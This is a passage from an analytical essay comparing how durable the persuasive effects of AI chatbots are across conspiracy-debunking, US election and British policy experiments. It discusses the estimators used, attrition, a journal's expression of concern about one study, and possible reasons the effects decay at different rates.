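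The controls' ratings of their own theory fell by only about 1% immediately after the conversation, so the problem is probably small. It would have to be much larger to explain the contrast with the election experiment. For only a third of the 16.8 points to remain while the debunking group's ratings did not change, the controls' ratings would have had to fall by about 11 points with nobody arguing against their theory.

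The results for other conspiracy theories include a proper randomised comparison. Participants rated 15 popular theories, such as the claim that the moon landings were staged. For theories they had initially believed but not discussed, ratings fell immediately by 9.39 points in the debunking group and 3.32 points in the control group, a gap of about 6.1 points. After two months the gap was 5.34 points (2.29 to 8.40), or 88% of the original. The share remaining could be anywhere from about 38% to more than 100%, but the best estimate is much higher than in the election experiment.

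Attrition is a bigger concern, since almost a third of participants were missing at two months. The loss was nearly equal in the two groups, and people in the debunking group who returned had started with about the same level of belief as those who didn't, but people who had changed their minds may still have been more likely to return. Costello and colleagues report that the effect would be 12.70 points if everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original beliefs, but they count only 14% of participants as missing. That is close to the loss at 10 days and less than half the loss at two months. If everyone missing at two months had fully reverted and everyone else had kept the whole effect, about 11 points, or 68% of the original effect, would remain.

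### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the article, a warning to readers while a journal looks into a problem. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had found that the screening rules in the manuscript didn't match those in the published analysis code. An error in merging files had also added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The authors gave the journal a corrected analysis and said that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

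The authors posted corrected files in the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, on 29 September 2026. The number of participants who passed screening fell from 774 to 748 in the first experiment, the one with a follow-up, and from 1,553 to 1,346 in the second. A net loss of 26 people is unlikely to overturn the first experiment's 17-point effect, though it could change the exact estimates.

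The archive's summary still states that the effect remained after two months but gives no corrected estimate, so the follow-up figures above are the original ones. The corrected analysis keeps the original restrictions on who is included in the follow-up. One of these was apparently that people had to complete the 10-day survey, since 565 people returned at two months but the original analysis used 529.

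Some independent evidence also supports the immediate effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. The article doesn't mention whether they surveyed participants again, so these experiments can't be counted as evidence that the effect lasts.

Costello and colleagues' 2026 study of newly emerging conspiracy theories followed up with participants, but only about theories that the chatbot hadn't discussed. In one follow-up, 270 people who had believed a conspiracy theory about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump answered questions two months later about a second attempt. Those who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden.

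The follow-up after the killing of Charlie Kirk was less clear. A month later, the debunking group scored 3.33 points lower than the controls on belief in other popular conspiracy theories (p = .044). When the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who had been less likely to return, the difference fell to 2.34 points and was no longer significant (p = .16), so selective return can evidently affect the results of this kind of study.

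### How the two experiments differ

The conspiracy experiment had a neutral control group, so its 16.8-point result is the effect of one chatbot. The election experiment compared opposing chatbots, so the comparable figure is half the gap between them, or about 1.4 points. By that measure, the conspiracy chatbot was about 12 times as effective in a conversation of about the same length.

The contrast in durability is harder to interpret than it looks from the percentages. The election effect seems to have shrunk by about 2 points in six weeks. In the conspiracy experiment, a 2-point rebound would have been within the margin of error and so not statistically significant. The two experiments therefore differ in the fraction of the effect that was lost, but don't clearly differ in the number of points, because losing a couple of points removes a much larger fraction of a small effect.

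Participants also started from different positions. Everyone in the conspiracy analysis believed the theory the chatbot argued against, so their belief had plenty of room to fall. The election average includes many people who already supported the candidate the chatbot promoted, and their support could hardly increase.

The election experiment also differed in that its participants were in the middle of a presidential campaign. The most common subject in the conspiracy experiment was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and no comparable campaign was trying to restore people's belief in a conspiracy behind it.

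The headline results also come from different estimators. The conspiracy result is a change in one group's average. That measure would have suited the election experiment poorly, because campaign news could have shifted everyone's preferences between August and October. The election experiment's 34% is instead the persistence slope, which is prone to noise, and its randomised comparison gave 26%. But the difference in estimators can't plausibly explain the whole contrast, since the randomised comparison for other conspiracy theories also suggests high persistence.

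### Other follow-ups of AI persuasion

Most other follow-ups look more like the election experiment. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults talk with chatbots that argued for a position on a political issue. When they surveyed participants in one experiment again after a month, 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained for conversations about 10 issues and 42% for a separate set covering a much wider range. Unless they state otherwise, they define a persuasive effect as the difference between people who had a persuasive conversation and a control group who didn't. The shares are therefore probably ratios of two randomised comparisons, which makes them more comparable with the election experiment's 26% than with its 34%.

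*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025) reports a more persistent effect in an experiment on immigration attitudes. The effect fell from 0.363 scale points to 0.206 after five weeks, about 57% of its original size.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which tested several chatbots against human persuaders on British policy issues, has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again, a median of 10 months after their conversations. Compared with a control group who had chatted with an AI about something non-political, the effect of the persuasive chatbots had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), or about 14% of the original effect. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, but they used the model they had preregistered for the immediate effect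 and changed only the outcome.

The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and chose how much to give away. Neither the AI nor the professional fundraisers still had a detectable effect.

| Experiment | Time since conversation | Immediate effect | Share remaining | How the share was estimated |
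|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy debunking, own theory | 2 months | 16.8 points | nearly all | change within the debunking group |
| Conspiracy debunking, other theories believed at the start | 2 months | 6.1 points | 88% | randomised comparison |
| Immigration attitudes | 5 weeks | 0.363 scale points | 57% | ratio of later to immediate effect |
| British political issues, GPT-4o | 1 month | about 10 points | 36% to 42% | probably randomised comparison |
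| US election, candidate preference | 6 weeks | 2.88 points between opposing chatbots | 34% | persistence slope |
| US election, candidate preference | 6 weeks | 2.88 points between opposing chatbots | 26% | randomised comparison |
| British policy issues, several models | 10 months (median) | 12.9 points | 14% | randomised comparison |

The one-third figure is therefore unremarkable for political persuasion, and the conspiracy result is the outlier. The randomised estimate of 26% is at the low end for a follow-up of about a month, but it is so imprecise that the true share could easily match the 36% to 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

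The two British studies also suggest that decay slows. If people lost a constant fraction of the effect each month and 40% was left after the first, only about 0.01% would be left after 10 months. The later study found 14%. The studies used different participants and models, so these figures aren't a measured decay curve, but the gap is far too large for constant decay to be a good guess. Much of the loss probably happens in the first few weeks, and a smaller part of the change then lasts much longer. If the same is true of candidate preference, whatever survived until October 2024 might have faded only slowly after that.

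### Possible reasons for the different rates of decay

No experiment has varied the topic, the competing messages and people's starting attitudes together, so all of the following explanations are hypotheses.

Competing messages are the most obvious explanation for the faster decay. A voter who moved towards Harris in August then heard about six weeks of arguments for Trump before the follow-up, whereas someone who came to doubt a Kennedy conspiracy may not have thought about it again until the next survey. But persuasion can also fade quickly without an election campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, after Britain's general election of July 2024, and still found that around 60% of the effect disappeared within a month. Competing messages could still have contributed, because issues such as immigration and taxation are in the news all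 the time.

The kind of belief the chatbot is trying to change may also matter. A conspiracy theory often depends on a few specific pieces of evidence, such as a supposed second gunman. Someone who has heard a convincing explanation for them may not return to the theory unless they find new evidence. A preference between candidates combines many considerations, and a conversation about one policy may simply make that policy more prominent for a while. The voter could then remember and accept everything the chatbot said and still drift back as other considerations become important again. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but so would several others.

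Psychologists distinguish between persuasion that comes from seriously considering arguments, which tends to last, and persuasion that comes from superficial cues or emotional appeals, which tends to fade. Costello and colleagues argue that the lasting effect in their experiment suggests participants had seriously considered the evidence. But the political chatbots also relied on facts and evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the researchers told every chatbot that argued about policy to focus on providing information, and most of the effect still disappeared.

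The same researchers suggest that long, rapid AI messages may leave people less opportunity to evaluate the claims and think of objections. That could explain why factual arguments from an AI sometimes produce only temporary changes. If so, AI persuasion should fade faster than human persuasion, but the researchers found no sign of this. The share of the effect that remained was 14% for AI and 5% for humans, though the human figure is too uncertain to show that AI persuasion lasts longer.

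Party loyalty could pull voters back to their original position in a way that doesn't apply to most conspiracy theories. The conspiracy experiments offer a partial test, because some participants believed that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election. The chatbot reduced belief in such theories by 10.61 points, so partisan beliefs can change. A separate two-month estimate for these participants would help test whether the change lasts. The first experiment probably had too few of them for a precise estimate, since its follow-up covered 529 people and more than a dozen kinds of theory.

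The debriefings may also have contributed. After the conspiracy study, the researchers told participants about the limitations of generative AI. The election researchers told voters that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, and if they did so before the October survey, some voters may have deliberately discounted what they had heard. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a debriefing before or after the follow-up.
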